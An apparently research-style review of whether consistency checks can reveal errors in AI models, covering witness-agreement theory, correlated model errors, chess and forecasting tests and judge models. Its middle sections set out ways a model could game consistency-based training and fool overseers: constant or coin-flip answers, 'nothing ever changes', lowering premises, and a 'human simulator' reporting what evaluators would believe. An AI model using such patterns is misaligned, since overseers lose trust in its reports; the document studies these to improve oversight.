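This argument depends on the witnesses being independent and more likely to assert a claim when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and each witness asserts it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. One report triples the odds, from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability to 25%. A second independent report raises it to 50%, and a third to 75%. If the second and third witnesses merely repeat the first, the probability stays at 25%. If each witness is equally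 likely to assert the claim whether it is true or false, reports leave the odds unchanged, and the probability stays at 10% however many witnesses agree.

Lewis accepted that each witness must have some credibility. Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in a 1985 book, argued that independence alone was enough. Michael Huemer in 1997 and Olsson in 2002 proved him wrong under the standard definition of independence, which is that one report gives no further information about the others once we know whether the claim is true. Under that definition, agreement can only amplify credibility that is already there. Huemer later doubted the definition and proposed weaker conditions, which allow agreement to create credibility from nothing but do not ensure that it does.

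### The impossibility results

Even with independent and partly reliable witnesses, more mutual support does not always mean a higher probability of truth. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, imagine several equally reliable sources, each of which reports one claim. Reliability r runs from 0 for a worthless source to 1 for one that never reports a falsehood. For two claims, the probability that both are true, given both reports, is

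a₀ / [a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)²],

where a₀, a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities, before anyone reports, that none, one or both of the claims are false. They compare two pairs of claims:

| | Both true (a₀) | One false (a₁) | Both false (a₂) | Both true after reports, r = 0.9 | Both true after reports, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Second pair | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

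Suppose a measure of mutual support, calculated from the first three columns, ranks the first pair higher. When the sources are very reliable, that pair is less likely to be true than the second. If the measure instead ranks the second pair higher, then that pair is less likely to be true when the sources are less reliable. This problem affects every such measure, because the argument assumes only that the measure ranks one pair above the other.

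The pairs also differ in how plausible they were at the start (0.20 against 0.10). Bovens and Hartmann show that holding this fixed restores the connection for pairs of claims, but not for sets of three. In their example, two sets of three claims each start with a 5% chance of being entirely true. The second set ends up more likely to be entirely true when r = 0.9 (65% against 61%), but the first does when r = 0.5 (17% against 15%).

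Olsson proved a separate result in 2005, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that needs only two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Suppose a measure gives their agreement a higher value when the claim has one initial probability than when it has another. One can then choose the chance that the witnesses are reliable so that the claim is less likely to be true in the case with the higher value. Only measures that give every such case of agreement the same value avoid this problem, and they are useless for comparing cases.

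A developer therefore cannot design an agreement score that always rises with the probability of truth, even for ideal witnesses. The theorems leave open whether a score could do so most of the time. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations in 2007 and 2008 and found that, for almost all the measures philosophers had proposed, the set with more mutual support was usually the more probable one. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) argue that mutual support is probably the best available guide to truth when more direct evidence is missing, as it is for a forecast for 2060. But their argument also assumes that the sources are independent and partly reliable. Most language models are partly reliable on many subjects, so independence is the harder condition to meet.

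### Are one model's answers independent?

Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of yes-or-no questions in some field. If its errors were independent across attempts, five matching answers would be right 98.6% of the time, since 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) = 0.986. If it always gives the same answer to the same question, five matching answers are right 70% of the time, the same as a single answer.

Actual models are often close to the second case. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each of their stock questions five times, 95% of the answers were identical across all five passes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Ding, 2026) describes a larger test, with 265,000 answers and 50 attempts at each question. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025) was wrong on 48% of the questions where more than 80% of its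 answers agreed. When Ding shuffled the answer options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement was on an option's position in the list rather than its content.

This problem is easy to miss because repeated samples are independent in another sense. Earlier draws do not affect later ones. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) discusses what this means for Condorcet's theorem, which states that a large majority vote is almost certainly right if the voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong. On a question that the model usually gets wrong, the draws can be independent, but taking more of them makes a wrong majority more likely. An overseer who does not know which questions these are learns from the agreement what the model tends to say, but much less about whether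 it is true.

Repetition does remove random slips. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that taking the majority answer over several chains of reasoning has raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points on reasoning tests. Mistakes that come from the model's training remain, because every sample shares them, and they may make up a growing share of errors as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, while the number of errors repeated in every sample stayed level or rose slightly.

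Using different models helps, though less than their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten language models judging other models' answers and estimated that together they provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives that figure when the correlation ρ is about 0.2. At that correlation, no number of judges would provide more evidence than five independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

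Some correlation between judges' errors is harmless, since all judges err more often on hard questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) allows for this by comparing a real panel with a simulated one whose judges err independently, given the correct answer and the question's difficulty. This is close to the philosophers' definition of independence. The paper estimates that its nine judges were worth two independent ones.

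Because the questions in a consistency check differ, the answers may be somewhat more independent than repeated samples. Asking about A and about not-A could lead a model to consider different facts, and compatible answers reached by separate routes are better evidence than the same answer twice. But a false belief that bears on both questions will distort both answers in compatible ways. A model that wrongly believes a treaty has lapsed can give 5% to "the treaty will limit emissions in 2040" and 95% to the negation, and still pass the check.

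Training on the violation score weakens even this evidence. Suppose that before training, a model's answers to two linked questions are consistent 90% of the time when they are substantially right and 30% of the time when they are wrong. Consistency then triples the odds that they are right. If training raises both figures to 99%, consistency leaves the odds unchanged. Lewis anticipated this when he dismissed as absurd the idea that unreliable reporters would serve the truth if they "fudged their stories into agreement". Training may still have made the model more accurate, for instance by correcting whichever answer was wrong, but an overseer can no longer tell this from the answers' consistency.

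## Which uninformative answers satisfy the constraints?

Training on a violation score rewards any answers that satisfy the constraints, including degenerate answers, which carry little or no information and which a model could give without analyzing the question. Some are easy to catch, but others pass every logical check that anyone could write.

### Four patterns and the ten forecasting checks

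The table below applies four answer patterns to the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues. In the simplest, a model answers 0.5 to every question. In the second, it treats each basic event as an independent fair coin flip and calculates the probabilities of combined events correctly, so "A and B" gets 0.25 and "A or B" gets 0.75. In the third, it imagines one complete future and answers 1 or 0 according to what happens there. The table uses a future in which A happens and B and C do not, except that B also happens in checks where A implies B or means the same thing. In the fourth, the model assumes that nothing ever changes, so none of A, B and C happens.

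| Check | 0.5 to everything | Coin flips | One imagined future | Nothing ever changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 = 1 | 0 = 0 |
| Consequence | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 1 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ 0 |
| AndOr | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 + 0.25 | 1 + 0 = 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 + 0 |
| And | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5 | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0 |
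| Or | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 | 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1 | 1 ≤ 1 ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0 |
| But | **Fails:** 0.5 ≠ 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 | 1 = 1 + 0 | 0 = 0 + 0 |
| Cond | **Fails:** 0.5 × 0.5 ≠ 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 × any = 0 |
| CondCond | **Fails:** 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≠ 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 1 × 0 × any = 0 | 0 × any × any = 0 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 1 = any × 0 + 1 × 1 | 0 = any × 0 + 0 × 1 |

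"Any" stands for a conditional probability whose condition is false in the imagined future. The formula multiplies it by zero, so the model's answer makes no difference.

### The constant answer

Answering 0.5 to every question fails three checks by a wide margin. Its scores on the arbitrage metric, where 0.01 counts as a failure, are 0.069 for Cond, 0.170 for But and 0.185 for CondCond. It fails the But check, for example, because "A" and "B but not A" cannot both happen, so if each has a 50% chance, "A or B" should get 100%, not 50%.

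Paleka and colleagues warn that "simply forecasting 50% probability for all questions will pass Paraphrase, ExpEvidence and Negation". The same forecast also passes Consequence, AndOr, And and Or, so a developer could not catch it with any number of questions from those seven checks. They expect a wide variety of checks to be hard to pass without a consistent world model. They are probably right, but the other three columns of the table show that a consistent world model can still be inaccurate.

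Dividing the possibilities into ranges also reveals when a model gives every event the same probability. Andrews and Sarkar built 14 events from four ranges of stock return. If a model gives all 14 a probability of 0.5, the probabilities of the four ranges add up to 200%. A bettor who stakes a quarter of a unit against each range is then sure to make a profit of 0.25 units, more than the average for the least coherent of their fifteen models.

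Constant answers can also satisfy constraints outside forecasting. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) considers rewarding a model for giving the same answer to a question when the image it refers to is altered. A model that always gives one fixed answer, whatever the image or question, earns the full reward even when that answer is wrong. The paper's remedy is to reward consistency only when the answers are correct, which isn't possible for a forecast about 2060.

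*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a score for finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning without labels. In early experiments, the score favoured two useless patterns: marking the first step of every chain as wrong, and finding no mistakes anywhere. The researchers added a penalty, but it applies only when more than about 75% of a batch falls into these patterns, so batches with a smaller share are not penalised. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for labels that a model can predict from one another. Giving every item the same label would make the labels perfectly predictable, so the method adds logical constraints, such as a rule that two different answers to the same sum cannot both be correct.

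### Independent coin flips

The coin-flip pattern passes all ten checks as long as the model can identify which questions are compounds, but it fails when the wording hides this. For instance, "the Democrats control Congress" looks like one event and gets 50%, while "the Democrats control the House and the Senate" looks like two and gets 25%. Both mean the same thing, so the pair scores 0.069 on Paraphrase. The pattern also fails on mutually exclusive events, since three candidates for one office cannot each have a 50% chance.

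However, a model can avoid these failures by learning which events are related, without learning how likely they are. It would give each of the three candidates a third. More generally, it can spread its probability evenly over all the possible worlds, which is coherent by de Finetti's theorem. Larger sets of questions make this harder, but they do not help against a model that does it perfectly. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large set of questions.

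An even spread can also score about as well as models' forecasts once the outcomes are known. In the stock test, it gives 25% to each range, 50% to any two and 75% to any three. Its Brier score over the 14 events is 0.214 whichever range the return lands in. The fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested scored between 0.197 and 0.216, so at least one did worse than a perfectly coherent answer that makes no use of the stock's history.

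### One imagined future

No valid logical constraint can rule out complete certainty about one possible future. As Andrews and Sarkar put it, "while dogmatism may make for poor forecast accuracy, it is perfectly coherent". They also point out that a model that had memorised the outcomes would be perfectly coherent, so a constraint that excluded certainty would exclude it too. In their stock test, someone who is certain of the wrong range gets eight of the 14 events wrong, for a Brier score of 0.571.

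Forbidding extreme probabilities does not help much. A model can give 90% weight to its imagined future and 10% to coin flips, and so answer 95% or 5% to each basic question. Any average of coherent forecasts is coherent, so this mixture also satisfies the constraints, provided the model computes its conditional probabilities from the mixture too.

An arbitrary imagined future is difficult to keep track of because separate conversations share no memory. The model would have to invent the same details each time, even for questions whose connection is not obvious. "Nothing ever changes" avoids this difficulty because the model only has to recognise the present state of affairs. It also satisfies monotonicity constraints. For example, if the model forecasts that the 100-metre record will stay the same for a century, the forecast time never rises.

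A less certain version of this pattern also passes all ten checks at the 0.01 threshold. Suppose a model gives 1% to every change, whether the question is simple, compound or conditional, and 99% to every "no change". Its CondCond score is 0.0099, just under the threshold. If one change in ten happens, its Brier score on the simple questions is about 0.10, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. An overseer could easily mistake this for skill, although the model's answers don't indicate which changes will happen. The score gets worse over longer periods because more things change.

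Questions on which something has to change can expose the literal version of this pattern. If ten new candidates are competing for an office and the model gives each a 1% chance of winning, its probabilities add up to 10% instead of 100%. But the model can pass this check by naming a winner, and its answers then describe an arbitrary imagined future again. Only an anchor, such as outcome labels, can show that this future is wrong.

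A reward for confidence can even push a model towards this kind of answer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, studied contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a language model's knowledge in its internal activity. A small classifier reads that activity for a question followed by "yes" and again for the question followed by "no", and gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

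[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the Negation check. The second penalises uncertainty, so answering 0.5 twice receives a penalty of 0.25 instead of zero. But Farquhar and colleagues prove that any way of sorting the questions into yes and no, however arbitrary, brings both terms to zero.

To test whether this happens in practice, they randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts about film reviews and trained the classifiers to find whether each review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), while many of the classifiers separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Their proof shows only that arbitrary solutions exist. Which one training finds depends on what is most prominent in the model's activity, and on the unaltered prompts that was often the review's sentiment.

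### Making an implication hold by lowering its premise

A model can also become consistent by changing only some of its answers, which is harder to notice. If A implies B, the model satisfies Consequence whenever P(A) ≤ P(B). It can therefore remove a violation by lowering P(A), even when the error was in P(B). If it sets P(A) to 0, it satisfies Consequence for every implication that starts from A, whatever probabilities it assigns to the consequences.

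Lowering the probability of a claim can be the easiest correction when the claim has many consequences. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that a carmaker goes bankrupt and a 20% chance to each of ten events that the bankruptcy would make certain. The nearest consistent answers, by squared distance, are about 21% for all eleven. The bankruptcy forecast falls by nine points and each of the others rises by less than one, because lowering that one forecast corrects all ten violations. Specific claims usually have more consequences than vague ones, so this kind of training may teach a model to avoid specific predictions.

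Checking the contrapositive ("not B" implies "not A") doesn't help, because for a model that passes Negation it gives the same inequality as "A implies B". The Cond check is also weak here, since P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) holds when P(A) and P(A and B) are both zero, whatever probability the model assigns to B given A.

A set of outcomes that covers every possibility is more useful, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the model cannot lower them all. But it can still shift probability to "none of these will happen". To find out whether P(A) is too low, a developer needs evidence about A itself. Comparing the model with a frozen copy from before training can at least show whether it has generally lowered its forecasts for specific events without new information.

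### Saying nothing that could be contradicted

A model that answers "it depends" states no probability, so its answer can't contradict its other answers. If the scoring program skips any set with a missing answer, the model can escape a four-question check by refusing one question. Andrews and Sarkar prevent this by accepting only a number between 0 and 1 and asking again after a refusal. The model can still give an uninformative number, but the checks can score it.

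If a model can answer with probability ranges, uninformative answers can again satisfy the constraints. Dragonevskiy restates the statistician Peter Walley's result that a set of probability ranges is safe from a guaranteed loss if and only if at least one coherent forecast fits inside all of them. A range from 0 to 100% contains every forecast, so a model that gives it every time will pass any logical check. That range may be an honest answer when the model knows nothing, but the checks can't show whether the model lacked knowledge or made no attempt to forecast.

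Written answers are even harder to check, because a statement such as "tensions may rise" is compatible with almost any outcome. Pres and colleagues propose an extra reward for specificity, which would give vague answers lower scores, but a model could earn it by inventing precise details about the future.

### Making linked answers add up

If a model detects that two questions are related, it can choose the second answer to fit the first. For example, it can answer 40% to a question and then 60% to its negation, which satisfies the constraint even if 40% was a poor estimate. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking about an event and its complement together made answers more coherent, while pairing events with weaker logical connections made answers less coherent. This is consistent with models adjusting their answers when a relation is easy to detect, although the experiment does not show how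 they do it.

A model can do much the same across separate conversations. When asked whether an event will *not* happen, it can estimate the chance that the event will happen and subtract that from 1. This is good practice, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest that training models to reason about related events could improve their coherence. But the subtraction works equally well whether the model estimated the chance carefully or made it up.

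More questions in the same recognisable form will not distinguish the two. Disguising the relation is more informative, because a model that adjusts its answers only when a question contains words such as "not" or "both" will miss it. Similarly, when Paleka and colleagues used their repair tool to make a forecaster consistent on particular checks, the forecaster did not become reliably more consistent on the others, or more accurate. But a model that detects every relation, however well disguised, can pass all of these checks and still start from bad estimates.

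### Reporting what the evaluator would believe

A model can also give detailed, confident answers that respond to the evidence but are systematically wrong. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and another part, the reporter, answers people's questions. They want the reporter to be a "direct translator", which reports what the prediction implies is happening in the vault. But training might produce a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

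The human simulator can be just as consistent as the direct translator. In the thought experiment, the person's beliefs come from a single model of the world and obey the laws of probability, so they pass every check in the table. Real people contradict themselves, for example by averaging yearly risks of war to get the risk for a century, so a reporter that copied them exactly would fail some checks. Training on the violation score could remove those contradictions without correcting the mistaken belief about the diamond.

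Farquhar and colleagues found a simple version of this problem. They added the opinion of a character called Alice to each film review, choosing at random whether she liked the film, and told the model that everyone agreed with her. Their classifiers learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Her opinions satisfied the Negation constraint just as well as the truth did.

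A model that simulates whoever is asking is easier to detect. Dragonevskiy considers a model trained on two authors who disagree about a claim and write in different styles. If the style identifies the author 70% of the time, ordinary training leads the model to assign the claim a probability of 70% when the question is in one style and 30% when it is in the other. Asking the question in both styles exposes this, but would not expose a model that always simulates the same evaluator.

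Requiring similar answers in similar situations might rule out the human simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a series of thefts in which a thief puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, faster each time. In the first nine attempts, the camera records the screen going up. In the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames. The human simulator abruptly switches from "stolen" to "safe", although the ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical. The constraint would detect this switch, but it needs a reliable measure of similarity. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the facts it describes.

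Rewarding a reporter for giving more varied answers does not work either. The Alignment Research Center points out that the reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers would vary from case to case, as true answers do, without being true.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that every set of consistency checks leaves some way to cheat, since otherwise the checks would be enough to determine the truth. They also say that their argument is far from conclusive. Even if a way to cheat exists, it could take more computation than answering honestly. If a developer compares randomly chosen situations, a dishonest reporter has to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of possible comparisons. A developer can also use outcome labels, but these need to include cases that fool the evaluator,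 because the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers on all the others.

### When a set of constraints is easy to game

Constraints are easy to game when some of the answers that satisfy them are simple to produce and independent of the evidence. One can test for independence by asking whether the answers would still satisfy the constraints if the facts were different. Answers that satisfy purely logical constraints always would, so a model can choose a consistent set in advance and ignore the evidence.

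How easily a model can game these constraints therefore depends on how simple the uninformative answers are to produce. Answering 0.5 takes no effort, but sufficiently varied checks rule it out. The coin-flip pattern requires a model to interpret words such as "and" and "or", and "nothing ever changes" requires it to recognise the status quo. A capable language model can easily do both. Keeping answers consistent with an arbitrary future is much harder. A human simulator needs a detailed understanding of people and responds to evidence, but only to evidence the evaluator can see.

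Constraints that include facts about the world can be much harder to game. Suppose the tester of the route-finding program that returns zero for every distance also knows the length of each road. The distance from the start to any other place must then equal the smallest sum of a neighbouring place's distance from the start and the length of the road from that neighbour. If every road has a positive length and the start is at distance zero from itself, only the true shortest distances satisfy this rule, so the program must find them to pass. Many equations in physics are an intermediate case, because they have trivial solutions until someone supplies measurements.

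A developer can look for this weakness before training by trying to write a short program that passes the checks. For the ten forecasting checks, a program that recognises the logical words and assigns coin flips would pass most of the time, even though it contains no facts about the events.

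## Can an overseer use inconsistencies to find errors it cannot check directly?

An overseer can use inconsistencies to prove that a model has made an error, but finding none does not prove that the model is right. Correct answers satisfy every valid constraint, so a set of answers that breaks one must contain at least one mistake.

Suppose 80% of a model's sets of answers are correct, and a consistency check catches 30% of the incorrect sets. A set that fails is certainly incorrect, but a set that passes has about an 85% chance of being correct (0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70)), only five percentage points higher than before the check.

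Here, a forecast is wrong if it differs from the probability that the available evidence supports. No evidence could support both a 30% chance that an event happens by 2040 and a 20% chance that it happens by 2060, so at least one of those forecasts is wrong, whatever happens later.

Fluri and colleagues proposed this use of constraints for models that outperform the people overseeing them. They mainly use constraints that hold without exception, which may find fewer errors than looser ones but should raise no false alarms. A single counterexample shows that a model is inconsistent, but proving it consistent on every possible input is computationally hard for most properties.

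The same logic applies when several models answer one question. If two AI judges mark 100 answers as right or wrong and disagree on 30, one of them is wrong each time. Together they have made at least 30 mistakes, so at least one judge has made 15 or more and is at most 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalises this calculation. A program works out every combination of accuracies that could have produced the judges' answers, and raises an alarm if none of them meets the overseer's standard. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) applies the method to graders who compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. Their disagreements ruled out both graders being more than about 46% accurate on each of the three verdicts (first answer better, second better, tie). But two graders who make identical mistakes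 never set off the alarm.

### Working out which answer is wrong

A violation alone does not show which answer to correct, but sometimes the overseer can settle this with evidence from outside the constraint. In one test by Fluri and colleagues, the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. A strong engine's estimate should hardly change when a player makes the move it recommends, so one of the estimates was badly wrong. The 68% estimate was the wrong one, because the rook move let White force checkmate. A person can verify this by playing out the moves.

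An overseer who cannot yet check a forecast for 2060 can still use inconsistencies to find subjects on which a model is unreliable. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether models could decide if a given requirement could be verified by an automatic checker or called for judgement, then presented the same requirements in differently worded templates. Anthropic's Claude Opus changed its answer on 33% of the borderline requirements and 5% of the clear ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did so on 44% and 7%. An overseer with time to review only a few decisions could start with those on which the model contradicts itself.

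The overseer should not assume that the remaining decisions are sound. GPT-4o looked almost perfectly stable when another model paraphrased the requirements, but only because it said that nearly everything called for judgement. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes a related problem with models that carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 was correct on 86% of the tasks that it approached consistently across repeated runs, and on 53% of the others. This is largely because easy tasks produce both consistent behaviour and correct answers. Among hard tasks, three of the four models were *less* accurate when they behaved consistently, at least under the more lenient method of marking. After the researchers allowed for difficulty, consistency was still linked to accuracy overall for three models, moderately for Google's Gemini and weakly for the other two. Consistency may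 therefore be least informative on the hard tasks, where an overseer most needs help.

An apparent violation can also come from the question rather than from an error by the model. Fluri and colleagues point out that some predictions affect what they predict. For example, if a trusted model publishes a 95% chance that a bank will collapse, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the collapse, while a published 5% might keep them calm. If two copies of the model separately gave these answers, they would contradict each other, even though either answer could prove accurate if published.

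### Equivalent chess positions

Fluri and colleagues chose chess because engines play far better than people and simple rules determine when two positions are worth the same. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Leela examined 400 possible continuations per position, enough for superhuman play.

The researchers checked Leela's evaluations against four constraints. The evaluation should not change after playing the only legal move, after playing the move Leela recommends, or when the two sides' positions are swapped. A board with no pawns and no castling has no forward direction, so rotating or reflecting it should not change its evaluation either. Positions for the first three checks came from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so the researchers generated them at random.

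| Change to the position | Positions tested | Evaluations differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

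Large errors were rare, but Leela still gave very different values to the same situation in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). When Leela used more computation to examine eight times as many continuations, failures on the recommended-move check fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a failure.

The researchers also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random positions, kept those where Leela's evaluations were most inconsistent, combined and altered them, and repeated this for up to 20 generations. With Leela examining 1,600 continuations, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.3%. The algorithm found fewer small differences than random sampling, but these matter little to an overseer looking for serious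 mistakes. A low violation rate on random questions therefore does not show that serious violations are hard to find by searching.

A violation rate is also a poor measure of skill. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of another engine, Stockfish, after adjusting how far each searched so that both were roughly as strong as Leela. On the recommended-move check, evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 5.1% of positions for one version and 1.6% for the other.

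Some researchers dispute whether such violations count as faults. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated a study that had found that Stockfish evaluates equivalent positions differently. The original study let Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead and included many artificial positions. They reproduced its results, but Stockfish was much more consistent when they used positions from real games and deeper searches. For any given position, they found a depth beyond which the discrepancies disappeared. Most discrepancies arose because Stockfish considers moves in a different order on the transformed board, so a search of limited depth can reach a different result. They conclude that this is a feature of how engines search, and that the tests are not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish.

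That is a reasonable conclusion for the programmers, who have no faulty line of code to correct, but the inaccuracy still matters to anyone relying on the evaluations. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish looked 20 half-moves ahead and gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns. With the sides exchanged, it gave Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns. At least one of those figures is misleading.

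### Forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, with 1,220 versions in total. They asked each question several times and took the median answer. They did not search for difficult cases, so the rates below come from a fixed set of questions. They counted a violation as strong if its score exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

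| Check | Sample | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation sum to 1 | 175 pairs | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 104 questions, four wordings each | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities move in only one direction over time | 50 quantities, five dates each | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 51 sets of four questions | 68.6% | 58.8% |

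The third check covered sports records, numbers of people who achieve a feat, and running totals such as new medicines approved. The models gave figures for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The violation score was (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ measures how closely the order of the answers matches the required order, from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match. A model that forecast a slower 100-metre record for 2032 than for 2028 but otherwise put the years in order would score only 0.05. A strong violation was therefore more serious than a single slip between neighbouring dates, and GPT-4's answers contained strong violations on eight of the 50 quantities.

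Random variation explained few of the violations. GPT-3.5-turbo produced a strong violation on about 6% of questions when given the same wording four times, compared with about 31% when given paraphrases. Many of its worst negation errors occurred because it overlooked the word "not" or gave the probability of the opposite event.

The bail test used records of real suspects from the news organisation ProPublica. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether each of 1,560 suspects should get bail, answering yes, no or undecided. For each suspect, the researchers created five versions with a more serious record and five with a less serious one, by changing the charge or the number of earlier offences. The constraint was that a worse record should never lead to a more favourable decision. The model broke it for 78 suspects, or 5%. Most of these cases involved an "undecided" answer, and only ten were reversals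 between yes and no.

This constraint depends on the researchers' judgment that it is clearly unfair to treat someone better for having committed more crimes. Earlier studies had asked whether a suspect would reoffend, but they asked about bail instead because an additional crime might, in unusual cases, make reoffending less likely. An overseer who disagreed with their judgment about fairness would have no reason to treat the 78 cases as errors.

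In a second legal test, a smaller language model predicted whether 500 cases involved a violation of human rights. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the predicted probability was already close to 50%. The researchers then used the model's internal weights to identify the fact it weighted most heavily. Paraphrasing that fact reversed half of the predictions that there had been no violation. As in chess, the rate of inconsistencies found depended heavily on the search method.

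### How newer models compare

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their violation rates are weak evidence about current models. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 350 families of logic questions, each containing several forms of the same question. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6% of the families and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on 60.3%. GPT-5.4's rate was only 50% when the questions contained nested negations. Reasoning before answering raised the smaller model's rate to 85.4% but did not help GPT-5.4 overall, because its gains on negation were offset by worse results with quantifiers such as "all" and "some".

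Contradictions also remain in forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a mean squared error of 0.047 on negation for a set of unadjusted forecasts. If that is the squared gap between 1 and the sum of the probabilities given to a statement and its negation, the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points. The researchers trained a model to improve such forecasts. When they instead used GPT-5.1 without special training, the negation error fell by 22%, but violations of monotonicity fell by only 2%.

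### Judging one rule or many

Models that oversee other models can also give contradictory answers. Developers often use a judge model to decide whether a chatbot's response breaks a set of written rules. They can show the judge all the rules at once or ask about each rule separately. If breaking any rule counts as breaking the set, the two methods should agree. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do.

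The judge answers yes (the response breaks the rules), no or unsure, which the researchers code as 1, 0 and ½. Its answers about a response s are inconsistent if

Y(s) ≠ max[Y₁(s), …, Yₖ(s)],

where Y(s) is the verdict on the whole set and Y₁(s) to Yₖ(s) are separate verdicts on its k rules. For example, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and a chatbot gave typical doses and said it would probably try it. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule alone. When it saw all the rules together, it found no violation.

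The study tested six judges on 500 conversations, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. Each judge had to give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict. The judges were still inconsistent on between 40% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 72% (Gemma-4-31B) of the conversations. Their overall verdicts almost always matched the individual verdicts in the same reply, so they could combine verdicts correctly. The inconsistencies arose because the judges read the rules differently, and nearly always more leniently, when they saw them together.

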